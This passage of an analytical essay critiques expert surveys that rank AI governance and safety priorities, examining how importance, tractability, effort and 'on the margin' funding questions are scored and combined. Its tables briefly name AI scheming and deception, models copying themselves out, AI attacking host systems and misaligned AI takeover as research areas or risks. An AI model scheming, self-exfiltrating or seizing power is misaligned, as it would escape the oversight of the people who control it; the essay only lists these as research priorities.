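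Choosing ten measures forces respondents to leave 17 out, which avoids much of the ceiling effect, but the constraint is still loose. If everyone picks ten of 27, the average measure appears on 37 per cent of lists, and the threshold for the eight recommended measures was only 40 per cent. Audits were well above that average, but a measure that barely passed the threshold was hardly more popular than a typical one.

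The choices may also reflect how measures interact. Giving outside researchers access to models did better when experts rated it alone than when they chose a combination of measures, perhaps because audits already serve much of the same purpose. Banning high-stakes uses did better in combinations. Uuk and colleagues caution that some of these differences may reflect inconsistent answers to a long, complicated survey.

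Uuk and colleagues' finding on feasibility is weaker than it sounds. They report that at least 91 per cent of experts considered each measure technically feasible, but this figure counts everyone who did not choose "not feasible", so it would include anyone who didn't know or who rated a measure without thinking about feasibility. Only 24 people commented on the subject, and several of them doubted that anyone could yet forecast a model's risks before training it. Respondents also had to assume a competent regulator and good execution, which removed many of the obstacles a real policy would face. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully consider costs, and that an expert who thinks a measure would work may still oppose adopting it.

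People can also endorse a measure that they don't expect to achieve much. In the 2023 survey, 84 per cent agreed that at least two people should make critical decisions about developing and deploying models. In June 2024, while still drafting their list, Uuk and colleagues asked 15 conference attendees how effective 37 measures would be, and the two-person rule was among the bottom five. Fifteen people are too few to settle how well the rule works. But it is cheap and sensible, so people can reasonably agree with it without expecting it to reduce risk much.

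The two surveys are not independent. Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both papers, at least three people answered both surveys, and the later one cites the 2023 paper as a source for 15 of its 27 measures. But the later sample included many more specialists on democracy, bias and biological threats, and only 8 per cent of its respondents worked in industry. Support for audits and risk assessments therefore extends well beyond the AI companies and the safety researchers closest to them.

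### From broad support to law and company policy

These surveys show that few experts oppose certain measures. In the 2023 survey, seven statements drew no disagreement, including those on risk assessments, tests for dangerous capabilities and identity checks on users of powerful models. If the 51 respondents had been a random sample, this would suggest that no more than about 6 per cent of experts objected to any one of these statements. They were not, so the true share could be higher, but a legislator could reasonably expect little expert resistance to requiring a risk assessment.

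Companies had promised some of these measures by 2024. According to Uuk and colleagues, leading developers told the White House in 2023 that they would use external red teams, share information about risks and encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies committed to setting out safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk.

Several practices have since become law. In August 2025 the EU's AI Act began requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

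Lawmakers have not strictly followed the experts' ranking. Third-party audits came joint third in the 2023 survey and were the most popular choice in 2024, yet neither law, as passed, required an independent audit before a model's release. The AI Act does require developers to notify the European Commission when a model crosses a computing-power threshold. This is similar to registering large training runs with the state, which came 43rd out of 50.

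Company practice also lags behind the promises. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) assessed eight leading AI companies with the help of an expert panel and found critical gaps in risk management and safety planning. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group where three of the 2024 survey's authors worked, published it. The institute asked companies about whistleblowing, external testing before deployment and their internal use of new models. The statement that companies should treat such internal use like a public release ranked 45th in the 2023 survey.

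## Surveys that score importance and tractability

Experts can agree that developers should take 50 different measures, but a funder still has to choose between them. To help with that choice, two groups asked how much each option matters and how hard it is, then combined the answers into one score. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied importance by tractability for areas of technical research, and Gekker and colleagues divided importance by effort for projects in AI security. The way the answers are combined matters a good deal, especially in Gekker and colleagues' survey.

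### Two statements and a promise score

O'Brien and colleagues asked how strongly respondents agreed with two statements about each area. The importance statement was that solving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The tractability statement was that about $10 million in additional funding over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that these funding and time limits put slow or expensive research at a disadvantage.

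Respondents could also skip an area or say they didn't know. Because "Strongly Disagree" counts as 1 and "Strongly Agree" as 5, promise scores can range from 1 to 25. The 53 respondents assessed about ten areas each, so each area received about five assessments on average.

The paper describes two filters for its list of the most promising areas. An area needed at least three ratings on each question and a mean of at least 4 ("Agree") on both. The paper lists the first 15 areas in this table. The number of raters is in brackets.

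| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which capabilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether models scheme, deceive or persuade people, or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
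| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding hidden capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 7 | Metrics and tests for groups of interacting AI agents | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of multi-agent systems | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 9 | Quantifying cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
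| 10 | Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |
| 11 | Safety of multi-agent interactions | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) | 17.63 |
| 12 | Mechanistic understanding of how models reason | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| 14 | Evaluation methodology | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) | 17.40 |
| 15 | Control of untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
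| 16 | Transparency and communication protocols | 4.00 (5) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
| 19 | Aligning AI with a plurality of values | 4.00 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 16.00 |

Two of the 15 published areas fail the second filter: the safety of multi-agent interactions, with a mean tractability of 3.86, and mechanistic understanding, with 3.5. The areas in 16th and 19th place pass. Exactly 15 areas meet both conditions, so the published list may show the 15 highest promise scores by mistake. The paper's discussion section describes evaluation methodology as the 12th-highest area, which is its place once the two failing areas are removed.

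The top area received three importance ratings, all 5s, and would have ranked third if one of them had been a 4. One respondent worried that research on forecasting capabilities could help developers build more capable models, which might cancel out the safety benefit. The promise score doesn't capture this concern, because respondents who think an area would increase the risk and those who think it would make no difference can only give the same kind of answer, which is to disagree that it would reduce the risk.

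### Tests at the top, theory at the bottom

O'Brien and colleagues found that respondents preferred practical testing and monitoring to theory. The last three places went to research on why deep learning works:

- how training algorithms search for good settings of a network (importance 2.00, tractability 2.33, promise 4.67)
- how the choice of training algorithm influences what a network learns (2.67, 2.33 and 6.22)
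- why networks can perform better when they have far more adjustable numbers than they seem to need (2.00, 3.33 and 6.67)

Three people rated each. Some applied work also ranked low. Training a model on feedback from another AI ranked 69th of 76, with ten raters, and protecting models from being copied through many queries ranked 73rd.

The tractability question probably favoured testing, because a new test is itself a measurable advance and a small team can often build one in two years. But this doesn't explain the low scores for theoretical areas, which respondents also rated low on importance. The third area on the list scored higher for tractability than some of the security work that respondents considered vital.

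### Important areas that $10 million may not move

O'Brien and colleagues list nine areas where importance exceeds tractability by the widest margin.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Gap | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 2.00 | 44 |
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 1.57 | 41 |
| Mechanistic understanding of how models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | 1.50 | 12 |
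| Stopping models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 58 |
| Protecting model weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 1.25 | 31 |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 1.14 | 23 |
| Detecting tampered models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 52 |
| Eliciting what a model knows but does not report | 4.25 | 3.25 | 1.00 | 39 |
| Using weaker AIs to train stronger ones step by step | 4.00 | 3.22 | 0.78 | 47 |

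Access control, which limits who and what can reach a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), tied for third in importance but ranked 44th overall. Confidential computing, which keeps weights and data inside protected hardware while a model runs, ranked higher because it scored better on tractability. Mechanistic understanding appears both here and among the 15 most promising areas, so a funder could see it either as a good use of the next $10 million or as an area that needs much more than that.

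The authors recommend coordinated programmes of more than $10 million, over two to five years, for AI-specific cybersecurity and infrastructure security. That may be good advice, but they didn't ask about larger sums. An expert who thinks $100 million would secure the supply chain and one who thinks no amount would help should both disagree that $10 million is enough. A second tractability question, about $100 million over five years, would have distinguished these views.

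O'Brien and colleagues' short-term advice also departs from the scores. Their summary lists "scalable oversight tools" among the recommended uses for less than $10 million, but debate, the highest-ranked area in the survey's scalable oversight category, came 32nd overall. They may have meant the monitoring of AI agents, which came fourth but belongs to a different category.

### What happens when the scale starts at zero

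O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the mean scores for importance and tractability because they wanted funders to prioritise only areas that did well on both. Multiplication penalises a low score on either question, but the size of the penalty depends on the number assigned to "Strongly Disagree".

On the published scale of 1 to 5, mechanistic understanding scores slightly higher than evaluation methodology, with 5 × 3.5 = 17.5 against 4.14 × 4.2 = 17.4. If the same answers were scored from 0 to 4, every mean would fall by one and the order would reverse, with mechanistic understanding at 4 × 2.5 = 10.0 and evaluation methodology at 3.14 × 3.2, or about 10.05.

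Subtracting one point from both mean scores changes the product I × T to I × T − (I + T) + 1. When two areas have nearly equal products, the one with the larger sum therefore loses more. For a given product, the sum is larger when the two scores are further apart, so starting the scales at zero instead of one penalises areas with uneven scores more heavily.

For most of the list this makes little difference. Mechanistic understanding falls from 12th to 14th, and the rest of the top 30 keeps its order. Access control, the most lopsided area of all, moves further:

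| Scoring rule | Access control's rank |
|---|---|
| Importance + tractability | joint 36th |
| Importance × tractability, scored 1 to 5 | 44th |
| Importance × tractability, scored 0 to 4 | 48th |

The scale from −2 to +2 that Schuett and colleagues used for their endorsement survey would be worse for multiplying scores. The product of two negative scores is positive, so the area in last place would get (−1) × (−0.67) = 0.67 and rank above debate, which would get 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55.

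Safety engineers have long argued about multiplying ratings like these. In one common method of risk analysis, a team rates each possible failure for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three ratings. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, examined the method in two English hospitals and called the multiplication mathematically flawed, because the ratings show an order but not the distance between steps. In their example, two failures both score 192, one rated 3 × 8 × 8 and the other 8 × 3 × 8. Adding one point of severity raises the first score to 256 but the second only to 216.

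*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) suggests putting the words back in place of the numbers as a simple check. "Strongly agree" times "neutral" has no meaning. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a risk analysis for particle therapy, raises the same objection and extends it to averaging several people's ratings. Taken strictly, that would invalidate nearly every ranking in this field. A more practical response is to recalculate a ranking under several reasonable rules and trust the parts that stay the same. Forecasting emergent capabilities stays first under all three rules in the table, but access control's exact rank means little.

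There is a case for starting the scale at zero. Suppose each mean stood for a probability, say a 90 per cent chance that solving an area would matter and a 50 per cent chance that $10 million would advance it. If the two were independent, their product, 45 per cent, would be the chance that the money advances something that matters. This works only if certainty that the money would achieve nothing counts as zero. On the published scale it counts as one, so an area that everyone thought vital but was sure $10 million couldn't advance would score 5 × 1 = 5, which is higher than the lowest-ranked area's score.

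Even then, the product of the two scores would leave out the size of the advance. 80,000 Hours can multiply its factors because the share of the problem solved appears in two of them and cancels. O'Brien and colleagues' first statement is about solving a whole area, while their second is about an advance of unspecified size. A respondent could strongly agree with the second statement whether the money would solve 2 per cent of the problem or 50 per cent.

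### How far a fixed sum makes up for neglectedness

O'Brien and colleagues did not ask respondents how neglected each area was. Asking respondents how they would allocate a fixed sum can make up for this, but only if they know or can guess how much each area already receives.

The survey gave respondents a short description of the area but no spending figures. If two equally difficult areas receive $5 million and $200 million a year, another $10 million triples the first budget and raises the second by 5 per cent. With logarithmic returns, that money produces about 22 times as much progress in the area with less funding. A respondent who knew the budgets might give that area a 5 and the other a 2, while one who didn't would probably judge only how hard the research sounded and give both the same score.

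A five-point scale also has little room for differences of this size. According to the essay *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scores span six orders of magnitude (a factor of a million), and its solvability scores span four. The essay's own estimate for tractability is two or three orders of magnitude. If that is right, how crowded a problem is could easily matter more than how difficult it is, but the survey combines both in a single answer from 1 to 5.

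The survey therefore offers only weak support for the authors' claim that tests for dangerous capabilities are "undercapitalized" relative to their importance. High scores show that respondents expected more money to help, but they don't measure how much funding the area already had. The authors also note that five of the 31 respondents who favoured these approaches named a lack of funding for top talent as the main bottleneck, but five comments are weak evidence about a whole field's funding. They report that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had already made $25 million in grants for testing AI agents on realistic tasks and planned to spend $40 million across 21 research areas.

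Fifty-two of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or 5 on both questions. The paper treats this as a strong signal of optimism, but it is weaker evidence than that. Each respondent rated about ten areas, in fields they had chosen because they worked on them, so most could be expected to rate at least one area highly.

### From interviews to a cost-effectiveness score

Gekker and colleagues, whose agenda for AI security appeared in July 2026, asked about importance and effort separately and counted existing work themselves. The 14 workshop participants each scored the projects' importance from 1 to 5, then discussed their reasons in small groups. Seven experts later scored effort on live video calls, where a facilitator could explain the criteria but not offer opinions.

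Two researchers searched publications, company blogs, code repositories and other public sources from about the past five years for existing efforts. They counted an effort only if it aimed at the specific project and was large enough to make substantial progress, so student projects and hackathon demonstrations didn't count. The results went into this formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

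"Cost" here means the whole effort involved, not money. It includes organisational complexity, the need for coordination and the difficulty of implementation. Funders therefore can't use the formula to work out how much good a dollar would do.

The survey converted importance answers of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, to match the descriptions in the scoring guide. This addresses two weaknesses of an ordinary agreement scale by letting respondents rate one project as ten times as important as another, and by making the lowest answer count against a project, presumably because that answer meant the project would do harm.

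After the conversion, a project's average depends almost entirely on how many people gave it a 5. Two ratings of 4 average 10, while a 5 and a 3 average 50.5, even though both pairs average 4 on the original scale. The paper acknowledges that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings.

### Two top tens with almost nothing in common

These are the ten highest-scoring projects on each measure, before the authors merged related ones.

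| Rank | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI (46.9) | Hub for AI security resources (2.29) |
| 2 | Government sharing threat intelligence with AI companies (46.8) | Audit protocols for AI companies and systems (1.74) |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents (46.0) | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (1.27) |
| 4 | Confidential computing (42.7) | Recommendations for incident response (1.00) |
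| 5 | Using AI to write more secure code (41.0) | Risk management framework for AI agents (0.84) |
| 6 | Public-private investment in security (38.5) | Threat models of AI attacking its host systems (0.65) |
| 7 | Organisations for sharing information and incidents (37.9) | Recommendations for incident-reporting protocols (0.59) |
| 8 | Audit protocols for AI companies and systems (36.8) | Technical security standards (0.54) |
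| 9 | Tamper-proof hardware for model weights (35.5) | Analysis of how AI capabilities affect society (0.53) |
| 10 | Provable prevention of specific actions (35.2) | Standard taxonomy of AI security (0.51) |

Only audit protocols made both lists. Two lists of ten drawn at random from the 68 projects would share between one and two projects on average, so being in the top ten for importance barely predicts whether a project makes the other list. This is striking because importance is half of the cost-effectiveness formula.

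Gekker and colleagues' published lists for importance and cost-effectiveness share two areas. One is information sharing, which combines three projects. It ranks highly for importance because of threat intelligence and for cost-effectiveness because of the reporting protocols, although none of the three projects made both top tens. The other is the risk management framework for agents, which was 11th for importance and moved up when the merger freed a place. Audit protocols are missing from the published cost-effectiveness list despite having the second-highest score. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge the omission in a note, but the section they refer readers to doesn't explain it. Irregular's own summary still includes assessment protocols among the most cost-effective priorities.

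The resource hub's first place depends on one respondent's answer. Its published average for importance, 8.75, and the standard deviation beside it fit only one set of answers: one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. After conversion these add up to 100 + 10 + 5 + 0 − 10 = 105, which divided by 12 gives 8.75. The single 5 accounts for 100 of the 105 points. Had that respondent answered 4, the hub's importance would have been 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness about 0.33, too low for the top ten. On the original scale the hub averages 2.75, below the midpoint, while the deterrence strategy averages 4.

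### What dividing by effort does

The paper reports importance and cost-effectiveness but not the effort scores or the counts of existing work. Because the formula divides importance by the product of effort and existing work, dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives that product.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource hub | 8.75 | 2.29 | 4 |
| Audit protocols | 36.83 | 1.74 | 21 |
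| Recommendations for incident-reporting protocols | 32.50 | 0.59 | 55 |
| National deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 0.18 | about 260 |
| Organisations for sharing information | 37.89 | 0.08 | about 470 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 | about 2,100 |

Across the 20 projects with published scores, importance varies about fivefold. The divisor varies more than 400-fold, even allowing for rounding, so it largely determines the ranking. If the projects were ranked by the divisor alone, nine of the ten most cost-effective would stay in the top ten.

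Effort must account for most of that spread, although Gekker and colleagues write that the number of existing efforts had the least influence of the three factors. The methods appendix doesn't give the effort scale, but it can't have been an ordinary 1-to-5 scale, because confidential computing would then need at least 340 substantial existing efforts to reach its divisor. The seven people who scored effort therefore had far more influence on the cost-effectiveness ranking than the 14 who scored importance.

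O'Brien and colleagues' formula scores tractability from 1 to 5, so low tractability can reduce an area's score by at most four fifths. Confidential computing ranked 23rd of 76 under that formula, but it has the lowest cost-effectiveness of the 20 projects here. The 1-to-5 scale may understate differences in difficulty, while the cost-effectiveness formula depends on estimating them correctly across a very wide range.

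Dividing by effort also favours projects that end in a document. The ten most cost-effective include recommendations, specifications, standards, protocols and a taxonomy. Workshop participants rated creating better ways to share information across industry and government only slightly more important than developing recommendations for how to share incidents (37.89 against 32.50), yet the recommendations scored about seven times higher for cost-effectiveness. Writing a recommendation is much easier than building an organisation. But a recommendation prevents nothing until somebody acts on it, and the score probably doesn't include the effort of acting. Participants may have rated the importance of the goal while the other experts rated the effort of writing the document, in which case the formula divides the benefit of the whole task by the effort of its first step.

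The "+ 1" in the divisor is easier to defend. The stated reasoning is that if four groups already work on a project, a fifth can expect to contribute a fifth of the total. This is an average share rather than a marginal one, but under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule the fifth effort adds ln(5/4), or 0.22 of the project's importance, which is close to a fifth. With square-root returns, the divisor would understate the value of adding to crowded projects, because the hundredth effort would add a twentieth as much as the first instead of a hundredth. The counts also miss confidential work inside companies and governments, which could make some projects look more neglected than they are.

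Ranking by a ratio has another drawback for large funders: it ignores the size of the benefit. Suppose a funder has $50 million and two projects that it can only fund in full. One costs $1 million and does 10 units of good, and the other costs $50 million and does 100. The first ranks higher, with 10 units per million dollars against 2. But if the funder pays for it, it can no longer afford the second and does a tenth of the good it could have done. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025), on how the British government appraises spending, says the ministry "does not simply rank different projects" with different objectives by their ratios of benefit to cost when it allocates money. A small team that wants to finish something useful this year has more reason to follow the ratio, provided it checks that people would use what it produces.

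## Surveys that ask where the next resources should go

Some surveyors ask directly about marginal value instead of calculating it from separate scores. They may ask whether an area should get more or less than it does now, have respondents choose the few areas that most need extra resources, or ask how respondents would feel about funding going to a particular goal. Respondents must weigh importance, tractability and neglectedness themselves and report only their overall judgment, so an expert who thinks an area is vital but already well supported should rank it low.

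### More or less than now

In the February 2026 survey for the Summit on Existential Security, attendees said whether various risks and fields should get more or fewer resources "on the current margin". The scores below are averages for the 59 attendees who agreed to publication, on a scale from −2 ("Much less") to +2 ("Much more").

| Risk or field | Mean |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 |
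| Better futures work, on how good the future will be if humanity survives | +0.51 |
| Misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems with the wrong goals seize power | −0.14 |

Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing AI-enabled human takeover. The mean score of 0.78 gives a total of about 46 points, and the 43 supporters would contribute 43 of those even if they all answered only "More". The extra points from "Much more" answers therefore exceeded the points lost to "Less" and "Much less" by only about three. Either few people answered "Much more", or negative answers offset most of those extra points.

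The organisers called the slight lean against misaligned AI perhaps the most surprising result for this audience. But the answers total only −8 points, so the mean would have been zero if eight people had each answered one step higher. If the answers had a standard deviation of about one point, the standard error would be 0.13, almost as large as the lean.

Attendees still seemed worried about AI. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent. According to the organisers, attendees broadly agreed in memos written for the summit that the risks from AI that does what its owners want, such as concentration of power, could be as important as alignment and got far too little attention. Someone who thinks two problems are equally important should usually put the next dollar into the one with less funding.

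Some attendees explained their answers in these terms. One thought all the listed issues deserved much more support, so they answered based on which seemed most neglected. Another wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it soon, but thought those agencies were a more likely source of authoritarian risk. A third wanted more work on AI-enabled takeover for a different kind of reason, which was that politicians and the public might find this threat easier to grasp.

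### Two readings of "on the margin"

Jan, the commenter who objected to how the organisers had chosen attendees, also found this question confusing. He guessed that some attendees had imagined the whole field growing and marked everything up, while others had imagined redividing a fixed budget. With a fixed budget, a consistent respondent who marks one area up has to mark another down. The organisers replied to Jan's other criticisms but not to this one.

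The ambiguity is serious because two people with the same beliefs can give opposite answers. Suppose both accept the invented figures below and expect logarithmic returns, so the best way to divide any budget is in proportion to importance.

| | Misaligned AI takeover | AI-enabled human takeover | Better futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 240 | 60 | 50 |
| Spent now ($ million) | 80 | 10 | 10 |
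| Value of the next million (importance ÷ spending) | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Best division of the same $100 million | 69 | 17 | 14 |
| Best division of $200 million | 137 | 34 | 29 |

The respondent who imagines a fixed $100 million would cut spending on misaligned AI from $80 million to $69 million, and so answers "Less". The one who imagines the field doubling would raise it to $137 million, and so answers "More". Both answer "More" for the other two areas. If all 59 attendees had shared these beliefs and split about evenly between the two readings, the mean answer would have been roughly 0 for misaligned AI and +1 for the other two areas. The published means follow a similar pattern.

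Misaligned AI is also by far the most important area in this example. It should get more than two thirds of either budget, even though the next million would do the least good there.

A respondent could also take "the margin" to mean the next few grants, with existing grants unchanged. On the same figures, all the new money should go to the two smaller areas until the budget has grown by about $17 million. A respondent thinking about the next $10 million would therefore want no change for misaligned AI and give it a 0.

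A respondent's answer therefore depends on how much growth they have in mind. An attendee thinking of the rapid growth that Coefficient Giving expects in its own grants could sensibly have marked up almost every area on the list.

Differences in how attendees read the question probably don't explain the whole result. The lean against misaligned AI came almost entirely from attendees with longer AI timelines, who had no obvious reason to read the question differently from everyone else. The organisers could check further by counting the attendees who gave no negative answers. Those people can't have been dividing a fixed budget consistently, unless they wanted to take the money from something not on the list. The overall average wouldn't help, because areas differ in size. In the example, the fixed-budget respondent's answers are −1, +1 and +1, which average above zero although total spending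 hasn't changed.

### Dividing a budget

The organisers could have avoided the problem by giving attendees a sum to divide. They might have written that the field spends $100 million a year, split 80, 10 and 10, and asked how attendees would split it instead. Both respondents in the example would have answered 69, 17 and 14. They would also have agreed on how to divide $200 million.

A fixed-budget question also shows how much respondents think spending on each area should change. The two respondents would raise spending on AI-enabled takeover by 71 per cent and on better futures by 43 per cent, but the summit's scale would record both as "More". If returns are logarithmic, the budget shares directly show how important respondents think each area is, whereas the summit's question does not.

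Budget questions are harder to prepare because the surveyor has to find out what the field spends now and decide where to count grants that serve two purposes. Respondents who see the current split may stay close to it out of caution, while those who don't may guess it wrongly. Some may give everything to a favourite area in the hope of raising its average. A surveyor who doesn't want to ask a budget question could at least add "if total spending stayed the same" to the original question.

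Even a well-designed budget question covers only one kind of resource. The summit's question was about "resources" and didn't distinguish money from people, although attendees broadly agreed in their memos that the field was short of talent, not funding. An attendee who thought work on misaligned AI had plenty of money but too few good researchers couldn't express this in their answer.

For an earlier survey, the organisers of the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum wrote to 54 AI safety experts at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, and 19 replied. One of the main questions was which talent AI safety was most "bottlenecked" by. This is another way of asking where more resources should do the most good, since a bottleneck holds back everything else. The survey included a separate question about what infrastructure the field needed.

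### Up to three choices

The summit's second question was which sub-fields it was most important "to direct significantly more resources to". Fifty-eight attendees chose up to three from a list of 14. The most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy (pressing companies to change what they do) and US-China relations. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15 per cent.

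That is about nine people. If everyone had used all three choices, the average sub-field would have been chosen by 3/14 of attendees, or about 12 people, so technical research was only three or four people below the average. The question also doesn't distinguish between attendees who wanted to cut technical research, those who wanted it to keep growing at its present pace and those who would have made it their fourth choice, because they all left the box empty.

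Current funding may be one reason for the order. Technical research has large, committed funders, while US law limits how much lobbying ordinary charities can do. Groups that may lobby freely can't offer donors the same tax deduction. One Anthropic employee has argued that research charities are "flush with money" while these advocacy groups are short of it, and that individual donors should switch to the advocacy groups. An attendee who agreed could consider technical research the most important work in the field and still give all three choices to something else.

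Attendees also considered timing. One chose sub-fields that would help people prepare to respond well if AI caused a serious but survivable crisis, because they suspected that the aftermath would depend heavily on earlier preparation.

The first question was mostly about dangers and the second about ways of dealing with them, so technical research's tenth place does not confirm the lean against misaligned AI. Advocacy could also reduce the risk of misaligned AI, for example by helping to pass a law that requires companies to test their models. One attendee saw information security, biosecurity and nuclear security as the way to avoid takeover. A funder who learns that attendees favour advocacy still has to find out what they want advocates to ask for.

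### How experts would feel about funding a goal

Rethink Priorities had asked about funding more directly in its survey of October and November 2022, which Open Philanthropy commissioned. Respondents said how they would feel about funding for each of the 53 intermediate goals, and could suggest other goals.

Asking people how they feel gives them room to object, and the funder had good reason to want objections. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* explains that for many goals the organisation was unsure both whether success was likely and whether it would be good or bad for society in the long run. It called the second doubt "sign uncertainty" and often passed over a goal because of it. Suppose achieving a goal is worth 10 units if it helps and −10 if it does harm. A funder who is 60 per cent sure that it would help should value success at 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units,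 a fifth of its value to a funder who is certain it would help.

Whether a goal helps can depend on the larger plan it belongs to. The survey therefore also asked for respondents' "theory of victory", the main high-level plan by which humanity could manage transformative AI and reach lasting good outcomes. (Transformative AI would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) In a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*, one of the survey's authors described five leading candidates:

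- Countries set up an international system to monitor AI development and stop unsafe projects, much as treaties and inspectors have limited the spread of nuclear weapons.
- The United States, probably with allies, uses its influence to prevent unsafe development, for example by controlling exports of AI chips.
- The leading companies put safety first and coordinate with each other, and their best practices gradually become industry standards and then regulations.
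- One company builds an aligned AI that is only just capable enough to end the period of greatest danger, perhaps by doing alignment research or helping to negotiate a treaty.
- Humanity muddles through with many overlapping safeguards and institutions that can adapt.

Aird drew mostly on the survey but included plans he knew from elsewhere, so the list doesn't show how many respondents favoured each.

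He gave examples of goals that help one plan and hinder another. The October 2022 US export controls on chips to China probably help the American-led plan, because they keep more of the world's AI capability in the West. They may damage the international plan by raising tension, although they could also give the United States more leverage in negotiations. Better ways to track AI chips would help both plans.

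Aird suggested weighting each plan by how much the community should focus on it, and then judging how much each goal helps or hinders each plan. The calculation below uses two of his example weights (20 per cent for the American-led plan and 15 per cent for the international one) and invented scores for the goals.

| Goal | American-led plan (0.20) | International plan (0.15) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
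| Tracking AI chips | +2 | +2 | 0.70 |
| Export controls | +3 | −3 | 0.15 |

Swapping the two weights leaves tracking chips at 0.70 but lowers export controls to −0.15. A respondent could go from favouring the controls to opposing them without changing their mind about what the controls do. A group that was lukewarm about export controls on average might consist of people who strongly favoured or strongly opposed them because they had different plans in mind. Ratings of goals are much easier to interpret alongside the respondents' theories of victory.

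A plan's weight can differ from its chance of success. As Aird pointed out, a plan may be likely to succeed without anyone's help, or may work mainly in situations that were never very dangerous, and extra effort then adds little.

Respondents who are lukewarm about funding a goal now may think that it can wait. Aird expected a later period in which the right course of action would be clearer and far more urgent. Some work could be left until then, when a hundred people might start on it at once. A treaty takes years to set up, however many people join in at the end, so anyone who wants one has a reason to fund it early. Aird thought a treaty less likely to bring large benefits than work with the companies, whose practices can change faster.

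### A survey from before ChatGPT

When Rethink Priorities announced the survey in March 2023, readers had to request access to a folder containing a summary of the results and were expected to follow its sharing policy. Aird approved every request. In July 2023 he opened the folder to anyone with the link but kept the sharing policy. Rethink Priorities noted beneath the announcement that he did this partly because he now weighed the risks and benefits differently and partly because the folder had reached its limit on individual users.

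Restricting a survey's results may be reasonable when sharing them could do harm, but it prevents other researchers from freely republishing the ratings beside newer ones to show how opinion has changed. Aird did discuss some findings in public, including the respondents' rough estimate of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2042.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, as the survey period ended. One of the survey's authors later wrote that ChatGPT and subsequent events had greatly changed what work AI governance needed, partly by opening opportunities to influence policy, and that readers might notice odd omissions. The author still recommended the survey as an overview for people who already knew the basics, and two training programmes had put it on their reading lists. The survey is more useful as an overview than as a guide to grants today, because a list of possible goals goes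 out of date more slowly than a judgement about which goals to fund next.

Opinion at Open Philanthropy was already shifting by April 2023. In *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, Muehlhauser (2023), who worked there and sat on Anthropic's board, gave his personal views. About two years earlier, he had written that it was hard to know which intermediate goals would clearly help. Now he tentatively favoured twelve policies, including licences for developing the most capable models, tracking of advanced chips and mandatory incident reporting. He warned that each policy had many supporters and many opponents among experts.

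Muehlhauser did not include a policy in his list of next steps just because its goal was important. He left out export controls on chips because the United States had already imposed major ones, which he thought had both advantages and drawbacks. He thought the world needed global regulation of AI, but he had not yet seen a proposal for a new treaty or institution that he expected to be both feasible and effective. Within a year, he had gone from weakly favouring subsidies for American chipmaking and AI research to weakly expecting them to do more harm than good, because they might bring advanced AI sooner. He added that further analysis could change his mind back.

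## Surveys that ask for exchange rates between goods

The summit's scale couldn't show how much better one option was than another. A surveyor can find this out by asking for an exchange rate, the number of units of one good that the respondent judges equal in value to one unit of another.

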